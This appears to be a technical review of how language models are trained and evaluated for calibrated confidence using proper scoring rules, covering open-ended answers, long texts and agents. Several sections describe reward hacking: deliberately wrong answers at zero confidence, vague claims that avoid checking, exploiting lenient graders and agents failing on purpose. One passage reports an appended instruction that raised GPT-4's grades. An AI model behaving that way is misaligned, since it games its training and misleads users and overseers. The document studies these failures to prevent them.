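This is half the update that would most quickly reduce the Brier score summed over all the options. Deliberate errors don't help, because the score covers the probability of every option, including the right one. The method is most useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. Otherwise, training directly on the Brier score is simpler.

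### Larger models and harder questions

The models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may be more likely to exploit a reward for calibration alone by giving deliberately wrong answers, so tests on small models may miss the problem. *Narrow Decision Models* mentions that TypeSafe trains its model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. This method may be similar to those in the experiments, but the details aren't public.

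Training was also unstable. In some runs, Qwen2.5-3B settled on a confidence of about 10 out of 100 while its written analysis expressed certainty. Tan and colleagues think the model was using a scale from 0 to 10, and that the reward then reinforced this because low numbers happened to score higher. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. Two Llama models stopped working partway through training under every reward tested, including ones that pass the test, which suggests that the training algorithm was the cause.

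All these methods need something to mark each answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because marking errors could destabilize training. Such errors also change what the confidence means, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer rather than whether the answer is right. If a grader rejects a tenth of all right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is certain of its answer gets the most reward by stating 90%.

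Even with a perfect grader, the right answer isn't always clear. When a HotpotQA question lacks the paragraphs it depends on, "not enough information" could be a correct answer that deserves 100% confidence or a refusal to guess. Tan and colleagues' answer keys count it as wrong, which teaches models to guess with low confidence. An answer key that counted it as correct would teach the same model to decline with high confidence, and the model could be perfectly calibrated in either case.

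## How can a probability distribution over open-ended short answers be scored?

The rewards in the previous section score one answer and its confidence, but a model can often give probabilities for several answers. For example, it might give one candidate a 60% chance of becoming a country's next prime minister and another 30%, and someone preparing for the result would want both numbers.

For a multiple-choice question, the Brier score gives a loss equal to the sum of (q − a)² over all the options, where q is the stated probability of an option and a is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Open-ended questions have no list of options, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and some of the probability belongs to answers the model didn't name.

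### Merging different wordings

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.3, leaving 0.1 for all other answers. If A is right, the penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

Now suppose the model splits A into two wordings, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton", at 0.3 each, and the scorer recognizes only one. The loss rises to 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.67, although the model has made the same prediction. Training on this loss would teach the model to guess which wording the answer key uses. Marking each wording correct separately raises the loss further, to 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 1.07.

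The scorer therefore has to add up the probabilities of equivalent answers, including wrong ones, before squaring. If it only compared each answer with the key, it would treat two wordings of the same wrong answer as different answers. The model could then split B into two wordings at 0.15 each. This would lower the penalty for B from 0.09 to 0.045 when B is wrong, and it would not raise the penalty when B is right, because both wordings would match the key.

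### The probability of unnamed answers

The table shows four ways to treat the remaining 0.1 in the example.

| Treatment | Cost if A is right | Cost if an unnamed answer is right | What the model gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every unnamed answer as having probability 0 | 0.25 | 1.45 | Honest probabilities and naming likely answers |
| Score only the named answers | 0.25 | 0.45 | Naming nothing, or only wrong answers |
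| Treat "none of the above" as one more answer | 0.26 | 1.26 | Naming nothing |
| Scale the named probabilities up to a total of 1 | 0.22 | 1.56 | Slightly dishonest probabilities |

Counting unnamed answers as 0 gives the right incentives, even though it sounds wrong. If the right answer is missing from the list, this adds (0 − 1)² = 1 to the model's penalty. Let p be the real probability of each named answer. Stating q instead of p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty, so stating p is best for any list. The expected penalty is then 1 minus the sum of p² over the named answers. Naming one more answer therefore lowers it by the square of that answer's probability.

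Without the extra penalty of 1, an honest model's expected loss is the sum of p(1 − p) over the named answers. The model can reduce this to zero by naming only clearly wrong answers and giving each a probability of 0, which is the confidence reward hacking described earlier.

Scoring with a "none of the above" option is strictly proper if someone other than the model fixes the list of answers. If the model chooses the list, it can name one absurd answer, put 100% on "none of the above" and avoid any penalty. A bonus for naming the right answer can fix this. Moving an answer with probability p into "none of the above" lowers the expected penalty by 2pr, where r is the probability already there. A bonus of 2 is always enough to outweigh that reduction.

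Rescaling the probabilities of the named answers to sum to 1 makes the score improper, even when the list of answers is fixed. If three answers have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first two are named, honest probabilities rescale to 0.667 and 0.333, but reporting 0.65 and 0.35 gives a lower expected Brier loss.

Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, studied partial lists of this kind, called "probabilistic top lists", for questions with known options. Scores based on proper rules that treat all the options alike can reward honest lists, and Resin finds the Brier score particularly suitable for comparing short lists with full distributions. For example, the scorer could spread the missing probability evenly over the other options. With 1,000 other possible answers, this would change the penalties in the table's first row by less than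 0.001. The log score, however, gives an infinite penalty when the right answer has probability 0, so the scorer would have to assume how many other answers there are.

### Where the probabilities come from

A developer can estimate the distribution from the model's own behaviour by sampling many responses, grouping them by meaning and using each group's share as its probability. This assigns all the probability to specific answers, but it requires many responses per question and a program to group them. Sampling error also increases the expected Brier loss. For a model whose real probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, using the shares from ten samples adds 0.054.

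*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduces BrierLM, a measure that estimates the Brier score from samples without this bias. The summed Brier loss equals

1 − 2 × (probability of the right answer) + (sum of all the squared probabilities).

The last term is the chance that two independent samples match, so two samples are enough for an unbiased but noisy estimate of the score. The estimate is 1, minus 1 for each correct sample, plus 1 if the two samples match. For short answers, "match" would have to mean having the same meaning.

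Sampling works well for base models that answer directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that it can be miscalibrated after instruction tuning or when the model reasons step by step.

**Asking for a list.** A model can also write its answers and their probabilities in a single response, which works even if the developer can't see inside the model. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) asked models to list all plausible answers, add "None of the above" for open-ended questions, and make the probabilities sum to 1. It compared this with asking for one answer and its confidence. The table shows the Brier score of the top answer's confidence, averaged over two open-ended datasets, one of general questions and one of medical cases. The last column shows the approximate score for giving every top answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy when it writes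 a list.

| Model | One confidence | Full list | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.333 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.288 | 0.210 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B after training with the RLCR reward | 0.289 | 0.189 | 0.22 |

The list helped a great deal, but without training, the smaller model still scored worse than a constant forecast. The "None of the above" option was important for that model, whose Brier score rose to 0.476 without it. GPT-4.1's score rose only from 0.210 to 0.226.

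Lists of candidate answers with probabilities make responses longer, and they work badly when a model can't easily generate alternatives. On olympiad mathematics problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a list instead of a single answer with a confidence lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67% and worsened its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298, though training largely fixed this.

Reasoning may improve a model's stated confidence because it acts as a form of sampling that takes little compute. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, while a measure based on many sampled answers remained reliable. Making the model reason at length before answering greatly improved its stated confidence. A second model that saw only this reasoning gave very similar confidences, which suggests that the stated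 confidence may just summarize the alternatives that came up in the reasoning.

**Reading token probabilities** takes the least computation, since the network already produces them, and it works well when each possible answer is a single token. For longer answers, it gives the probability of only one wording. In the earlier example, it would give 0.3 for "Geoffrey Hinton" when the model's probability for that person is 0.6. Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording is infeasible. If the model reasons first, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

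### Training text generators with other proper scores

Developers also train token probabilities, normally with the log score. In 2024, Shao and colleagues tried the Brier score and the *spherical score*, which divides the probability of the actual token by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Both are strictly proper. A model that predicts every next token with the true probabilities also gives every passage its true probability, so all three scores have the same optimum.

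The three scores still produced different models, because real training stops short of the optimum they share. Among models trained from scratch, those trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best translations and summaries, and those trained with the Brier score came last. The log score's two alternatives were more useful for fine-tuning models already trained with it. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions with the Brier score instead of the log score raised its English–German translation score from 25.4 to 29.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. For LLaMA-13B, the gain was only 0.2 points. In a smaller translation model, the log score got worse as the Brier score and the translations improved.

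*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) extends squared-error scoring to models that generate text through continuous values. None of these token-level scores treats different wordings of the same answer as equivalent, so a model gets no credit for putting probability on another correct phrasing.

### Scoring one named answer

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast news events with the shortest possible list. The model names one answer with probability q, and all other answers count as having probability 0. The summed Brier loss is then (1 − q)² if the answer is right and 1 + q² if it is wrong. Reversing the sign and adding 1 gives their *free-form Brier score*:

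1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

Higher scores are better, and a confidence of 0 always scores 0. The score is the same as the RLCR reward. Chandak and colleagues admit in a footnote that giving the other answers a probability of 0 is "technically incorrect". Doing so doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, but the score leaves out anything the model knows about its second guess.

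A scoring rule can easily omit the penalty of 1 for a missing right answer. The forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) also records one answer and its confidence c on multiple-choice questions, but its loss is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. On its own, this loss encourages deliberate errors, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence has a loss of 0.

Chandak and colleagues used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They trained a model on about 52,000 such questions, all about events up to April 2025. Over 40% of the initially selected questions contained their own answer. Training on questions with these leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting.

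They compared three rewards on a separate set of validation questions, using Qwen3-8B. Rewarding accuracy alone gave a negative free-form Brier score, which is worse than always stating 0% confidence. Rewarding the free-form Brier score alone improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. As with RLCR, an honest guess that is 10% likely to be right has an expected reward of only 0.01. Adding another 1 for a right answer raises that to 0.11. With this combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was also more accurate, and its free-form Brier score was just as good.

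In a smaller experiment with 20,000 open-ended questions, training raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the free-form Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.037 before training and 0.050 after. So the untrained model's confidences scored worse than a constant, while the trained model's helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

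The final test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that weren't in the training data. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better free-form Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, although some other large models were more accurate. Training also improved its calibration on general benchmarks of facts and reasoning. But training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve yes/no forecasts, so the final training set also included 2,000 yes/no questions.

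### Rewarding several answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

(number of right answers) − (average of (q − a)² over the K answers).

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the answer adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This always rises with p, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving wrong answers. To stop the model from collecting the reward twice for the same answer, the reward is zero if any answers are duplicates. The model also gets a separate reward for following the required format. If a question has only one right answer, the model loses this format reward when its confidences add up to more than 1.

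In the experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained to give three answers per problem on three tasks. In the medical task, several diagnoses could be right for the same patient. The second task used HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary information removed, and each question had one right answer. The third required short programs, which can be correct in many ways. The table compares the multi-answer version of RLCR with ordinary RLCR, whose answer sets consist of three separate samples.

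| Measure | Medical | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per set | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| Accuracy of one answer (the first, if the model lists several) | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| ECE of that answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens per set | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

The multi-answer model covered more right answers on every task. It also used less than half as many tokens, because it didn't repeat its reasoning for each sample. But on the medical task its first answer was right much less often, so a user who wants a single diagnosis would be better off with ordinary RLCR.

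Calibration got much worse on HotpotQA because the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1. The right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. The rules let the model leave some probability for answers it hadn't named, and the reward favoured these lower totals, but the model rarely produced them during training and so didn't learn to use them.

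### Deciding whether two answers match

All of these scores rely on a program that decides whether an answer matches the key. The simplest method, exact match, accepts only the wording in the key. Language models judge answers much more accurately when they can see the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured graders' agreement with the correct verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it compared answers with the key. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. On science and general knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors leading models made without the key came from accepting wrong answers.

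These figures show how well models recognize a match with the answer key, but the key can be incomplete or out of date. The human graders in the science and general knowledge tests also worked from the key, and the researchers kept only questions with one right answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, instead had people look up the facts. They estimate that in one dataset, about 30% of the answers marked wrong against the key were right. The table shows how several graders performed on 384 answers from that dataset.

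| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Checking whether the answer contains the key | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| Language model with the key, right/wrong verdict | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm. It accepts answers that match the answer key and checks other answers against evidence it retrieves from Wikipedia using only the question. FactForm costs about four times as much as a language model given only the key, and is less accurate when the key is complete.

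Grading errors can reverse a comparison between two sets of confidences for the same answers. Suppose one method gives an answer a confidence of 0.72 and another gives it 1. If the answer is right, the second method's Brier loss is lower by 0.08. If the grader wrongly rejects the answer, the first method's loss is lower by 0.48. The error has moved the comparison by 0.56, which is twice the difference between the two confidences. In general, the total shift is

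−2 × average of (first confidence − second confidence) × (grade − truth).

Errors on answers where the two methods agree therefore have no effect, while errors that all go in one direction can add up. In a pilot study with 141 answers, exact match rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Recalibrating the models' confidence improved the Brier score by 0.239 when answers were graded by exact match, but worsened it by 0.103 when they were graded by humans. If users had accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, recalibration would have led them to reject 57 more right answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

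Grading errors also affect training, because the model learns to predict the grader's verdicts. With the right/wrong language model grader in the table, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting only about 72% confidence in an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

A model might also learn to write answers that a grader accepts too easily, such as vague ones or several answers in one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* didn't test this. In the forecasting work, the same group used one model to grade answers during training and a different one for the final test, so that the forecaster couldn't benefit from exploiting the first grader's weaknesses. The two graders agreed on about 97% of responses and were accurate at least 95% of the time in manual checks.

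## How can the uncertainty in a long written answer be scored?

A one-paragraph biography may contain ten factual claims. The model that wrote it might be almost certain of the person's profession, fairly sure of their employers and barely better than guessing about their birthplace. A single confidence score can't describe these differences. If the score means the chance that every claim is right, ten independent claims that are each 90% likely give 35%, and fifty give about 0.5%. If it means the expected share of claims that are right, the score is 90% in both cases, but a reader can't tell which claims to check.

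Writers also tend to express uncertainty in words such as "probably", but a scoring rule requires a number. Researchers have obtained numbers by scoring a reader's predictions, by converting the text into reports on a list of points, and by having the model rate each of its own sentences.

### Scoring the reader's predictions

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its texts can make calibrated predictions. Their training method follows from this definition:

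1. The model writes a paragraph in response to an open-ended request.
2. A reader of the paragraph gets a related question and gives a probability for each possible answer.
3. The log score compares these probabilities with the right answer, and the result is the model's reward.

For example, the trained model wrote a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. It gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and other books 5%. A reader who trusts the paragraph gives the right answer, *Treasure Island*, a probability of 0.75, for a log loss of 0.29. If the paragraph had asserted that the book was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the same reader would have given the right answer almost no chance, and the loss would have been very large.

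A paragraph can be scored through the prediction a reader makes from it, because that prediction has a probability and an outcome, while the paragraph has no single one of either. The log score is strictly proper, so a reward based on it is highest in expectation when the text leads the reader to the true probabilities. Calibrated predictions of this kind also give the reader the guarantees of decision calibration.

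### Building a simulated reader

Reinforcement learning needs far more predictions than people can supply, so Band and colleagues had a large language model act as the reader, then trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the answers that the paragraph offers to the question, and the other gives each a probability. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of 0.

Since the second model rates each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give every answer 100% would get a perfect log score. The reward therefore includes a penalty of λ times the difference between the total and 1, with λ greater than 1. Scaling up the probabilities so that their total rises from 1 to 1 + e improves the log score by log(1 + e), which is at most e, but increases the penalty by λe.

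The questions came from TriviaQA. A language model turned each one into a request for a paragraph on the same subject.

The base model, Llama 2 7B, also had to learn to express uncertainty. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from it on each subject and had another model merge them into one, with confidences based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs before starting reinforcement learning, then penalized it during that training for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. This penalty limits how much Llama can exploit mistakes by the simulated reader.

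The table compares the result with a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer, without regard for confidence. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Reader | Trained for correctness | Fine-tuned on merged paragraphs | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | People | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
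| Science exam questions | Simulated | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, all factual claims | Simulated | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

The model trained for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, which means readers took its unhedged claims as certain. Linguistic calibration removed most of this calibration error on trivia without lowering accuracy. It helped less on unfamiliar subjects, where the remaining calibration error was large.

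ECE can't show whether the confidences were informative. The log score would reflect this, but Band and colleagues didn't report it because some readers gave the right answer a probability of 0, which makes the loss infinite. Their plots show that confidences varied widely and that accuracy rose with confidence, so the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy.

### Which reader, and which questions?

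A text can be linguistically calibrated only for a particular reader. If the reader used in training treated "70%" as 50%, the model would learn to write a higher number to convey 70%, and a reader who took its numbers literally would become overconfident.

The close match between people and the simulated reader on TriviaQA is encouraging, but the test was easy because many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Band and colleagues name ambiguous phrases as a problem for future work. They also told readers to ignore any prior knowledge of the answer, whereas a doctor would combine a model's diagnosis with their own judgement.

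The choice of questions matters just as much. Training used one question to score each paragraph, and the request for the paragraph was a rewording of that question, so the request revealed which claim would be scored. The other claims had no direct effect on the reward. This may partly explain why calibration was so much worse in the biographies, where the test covered every factual claim, although the task was also new to the model. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which sentence of a long answer someone will rely on.

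### Turning a text into a list of points

In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) ask a language model whether a text agrees with a statement, which is simpler than asking for the simulated reader's probabilities. They developed their method, ElicitationGPT, for courses in which students review each other's homework, and they treat the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth.

1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as "the proof leaves out the base case".
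2. It checks which points each instructor review supports. The share of reviews that support a point becomes that point's base rate.
3. It checks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
4. A proper score compares the student with the instructor on each point, and the method combines the scores, for example by averaging them.

Wu and Hartline score individual points with a "V-shaped" rule. The table applies the version of this rule given in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) to a mistake that occurs in 20% of submissions. Higher scores are better.

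| The student's review | Score if the mistake is there | Score if it isn't | Average for a student who hasn't looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the mistake | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Denies the mistake | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Finding a rare mistake earns the most, and a student who hasn't read the homework can't gain on average by bluffing.

### What "proper" guarantees here

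Wu and Hartline prove that ElicitationGPT is proper if the language model reads every text correctly and if students either know the truth about a point or know only its base rate. Under these conditions, a student does best by writing what they believe the instructor's review will say, including any errors they expect it to contain.

The assumption about knowledge is reasonable for homework, where a student who spots a mistake can usually point to it, but it poorly fits an AI that is often 40% or 70% sure. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 25% chance that the table contains the mistake. Reporting it has an expected score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.53, while saying nothing earns 0.5. The reviewer therefore has a higher expected score for flatly asserting something that is probably false, just because it is slightly more likely than usual. Rewarding a word like "probably" would require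 a finer scale than agree, disagree and not mentioned, and a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, on each point.

According to Lu and colleagues, the method stays proper even if the language model sometimes reverses the meaning of a student's statement, as long as it does so less than half the time and reads the instructor's reviews correctly. However badly the model reads the student's review, someone who knows nothing about the particular homework can't expect to score higher than "I don't know", even with a text designed to confuse the model. Whatever the model extracts from such a text is a fixed set of reports, and no fixed set has a higher expected score than the base rates.

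Asking a language model directly for a grade doesn't protect against manipulation. Wu and Hartline added an instruction to the end of student reviews telling GPT-4 to give a slightly higher score. The average grade rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about manipulation.

These guarantees don't cover claims outside the list. The points on the list come from the reference texts, so the method doesn't penalize an invented claim on a subject that no reference mentions. It also needs several reference texts on comparable tasks to estimate the base rates, and many chatbot requests don't have them.

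### Fitting the score to human judgement

A proper score can still reward the wrong things. A student can comment on a submission's length or neatness without checking the proof, and a plain average gives these comments as much weight as comments about correctness. The most reliable version of Wu and Hartline's ElicitationGPT scores only the two topics with the most points. In three classes, its scores had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's grades for students' reviews, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Grades given directly by GPT-4 had correlations of 0.84, 0.73 and 0.43. ElicitationGPT's scores were more closely related to students' overall course grades than either GPT-4's grades or the instructor's review grades were. But the classes had only 23, 24 and 12 students, and when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in the two larger ones, the correlations with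 the instructor's grades fell to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because of poor summaries.

Lu and colleagues instead learn how much each point should count. A point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the student's report (agree, disagree or not mentioned) and the truth. They choose these scores to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's grades, while keeping the scoring rule proper. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard methods can find the best solution.

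For individual reviews, the fitted score had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's grade, compared with 0.29 for the average of V-shaped scores. In one assignment, it gave the most weight to points about correctness and little to points about clarity. However, each assignment had only about two dozen reviews, and six numbers had to be chosen for every point, so some of the close fit may be due to chance. Lu and colleagues got a similar correlation, 0.71, when they fitted the score to grades from a language model. Students could manipulate a language model that graded them directly, but the fitted score has the guarantees above.

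Wu and Hartline suggest that textual scoring rules could also improve the training of language models, but neither paper tests this.

### A confidence for each sentence

Later work on training language models has tended to express confidence in numbers rather than phrases. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) left linguistic calibration out of its comparisons because confidence phrases are hard to compare automatically. Its model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A language model then checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality score, also from 0 to 10. Both numbers are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average log score over the sentences. The expected reward is therefore highest when each stated confidence equals the expected factuality score.

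Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on texts about people, places and other subjects that chatbot users had asked about. The table gives results for rating fixed texts, so a model can't improve its score by writing easier sentences. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

| Method | Chatbot subjects | People | Assorted subjects (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
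| Asking the untrained model | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.05 |
| Comparing many sampled texts (LUQ) | 0.15, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.64 | 0.17, 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.09, 0.51 | 0.17, 0.56 | 0.18, 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning with the log score | 0.06, 0.57 | 0.09, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.06, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.66 | 0.10, 0.63 |

For DPO, each pair contained the same text twice, once with the confidences that matched the fact-check and once with random wrong ones.

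The sampling method ranked sentences about as well as the models trained with reinforcement learning, but the trained models had the advantage of producing calibrated confidences along with the text. On one test set, this took a twentieth of the time that the sampling method needed. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so each detects some errors that the other misses.

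### Texts that avoid checkable claims

Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't penalize false sentences, only misplaced confidence in them. On its own, such a reward encourages a model to avoid difficult claims. A sentence that is 70% likely to be true has an expected log loss of 0.61 even if the model states 70%. Replacing it with "She was a person of great influence in her field" might bring the loss close to zero, as would replacing it with an obvious falsehood and stating 0%. This is confidence reward hacking again, except that the model can also say something true but useless. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative text and report that the length and factual accuracy of the answers didn't change, so their models don't seem to have done this.

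Scoring a reader's predictions penalizes a paragraph for leaving out the answer. If a question has ten equally plausible answers and the paragraph doesn't address it, a sensible reader gives each one 10%, for a log loss of 2.3. If the paragraph instead states the writer's honest probabilities of 70% for one answer and 30% for another, the expected loss is 0.61. Band and colleagues' simulated reader gives a probability of 0 to any answer the paragraph never mentions, which makes the penalty for leaving out the answer even larger.

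This only works for claims that someone asks about. In the biography test, the linguistically calibrated model wrote that it was "certain" that the racing car designer Rory Byrne had a profound impact on Formula 1, but it was unsure whether Byrne, who is South African, was born in Ireland or Scotland. Band and colleagues filtered out subjective claims before checking the rest, but they still attribute their fine-tuned model's higher accuracy on biographies to its less precise claims. Besides the accuracy and calibration of each claim, we therefore need to measure how much the text tells the reader, for example by counting how many questions about the subject it helps them answer.

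### Which confidence signals work for long answers?

Many long answers lead to one conclusion, such as the result of a physics problem, and a single probability makes sense for that conclusion. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of obtaining this probability. They applied all four to the same 685,000 responses, which they collected from up to 20 open-weight models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions.

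| Method | Where the confidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a probability after its answer | Mostly a few high values, unrelated to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | Often close to 1, whether or not the answer was right |
| Claim-conditioned probability | The product of a confidence for each token | Close to 0 for all long answers |
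| Answer consistency | The share of ten sampled responses with the same conclusion | Well calibrated across models and datasets |

The third method fails because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model is 99% confident in each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 0.00004. Responses to the hardest questions averaged more than 1,000 tokens, even for models without special reasoning training.

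In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one letter, even when it was wrong, whereas their base versions spread it more widely. Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. The probability became concentrated on one letter in gpt-oss and Magistral, which tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning. It remained spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which considered several options. Müller and colleagues can't say what caused the difference because the developers' training methods aren't public.

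Such a collapse is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because rescaling can't recover which answers are wrong.

The result for answer consistency seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that sampled answers were poorly calibrated when models reasoned step by step. Part of the explanation may be that Müller and colleagues summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if confidence is always too low. Their task also differed, because they split each multiple-choice question into four, each asking whether one option was correct.

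Answer consistency fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, and it rates only the conclusion. A response can reach the right number by relying on a false statement about physics, and this benchmark would not detect the error.

### Scoring each step of an agent's work

An AI agent that books a flight or fixes a program also produces a long record, and its chance of success changes along the way. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent state the probability of eventual success at every step. Their *Trajectory Proper Score* is

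Σ wₜ S(qₜ, a),

where qₜ is the probability stated at step t, a is 1 if the task succeeds in the end and 0 if it fails, S is a strictly proper score and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. By default, early steps count more. With four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At each step, the best statement is the true probability given what has happened so far, so the total is highest only if every statement is honest.

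Combining an agent's stated probabilities before scoring them can reward dishonesty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success at the first step and learns at the second that its chance is now 80%. If the evaluator scores the average of the two stated probabilities, an honest agent is scored on 65%. By claiming 100% at the second step, the agent could raise the average to 75%, which is closer to the true 80% and has a better expected score.

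Raghu and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. The model's stated confidences were mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating them lowered the average log loss by 5.67 but barely changed a standard measure of how well they ranked successes above failures. The recalibrated forecasts were only 0.008 better than a constant base-rate forecast, so the model's confidence contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

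Unfinished tasks are another difficulty. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 that ended because of malformed output. The runs that reached the limit were about three times as long as the finished ones, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups, which an evaluation of only finished runs would not show.

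Ideally, an evaluator would restart each unfinished run many times and use its success rate in place of the missing outcome. Raghu and colleagues prove that this keeps the score proper for the steps observed if the limit doesn't depend on how the run was going. Their alternative, which takes less compute, counts unfinished runs as failures, which changes the question to whether the agent will succeed within the limit. Including these runs lowered the average log loss on WebShop from 0.82 to 0.66, although the forecasts were the same, because the recalibrated confidences were fairly low and the added runs all counted as failures.

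The guarantee assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed and only its forecasts can change. If a developer used the score alone as a training reward, the agent could score well by failing on purpose and predicting failure from the start. Adding 1 for success to a Brier version of the score, as RLCR does for single answers, would remove the incentive to fail deliberately, but it could still lead the agent to choose a less reliable approach. An approach that works 70% of the time but stays uncertain until the end would have an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. One that works half the time, but whose outcome is clear immediately, would have an expected reward of 0.50.

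## What can be scored when no known outcome settles the question?

A proper score compares a stated probability with an outcome, so it matters what could supply the outcome.

| What could settle the question | Example | What a developer can score |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key | In which year did a treaty take effect? | The probability, immediately |
| A later event | Will a bill become law by June? | The probability, after the event |
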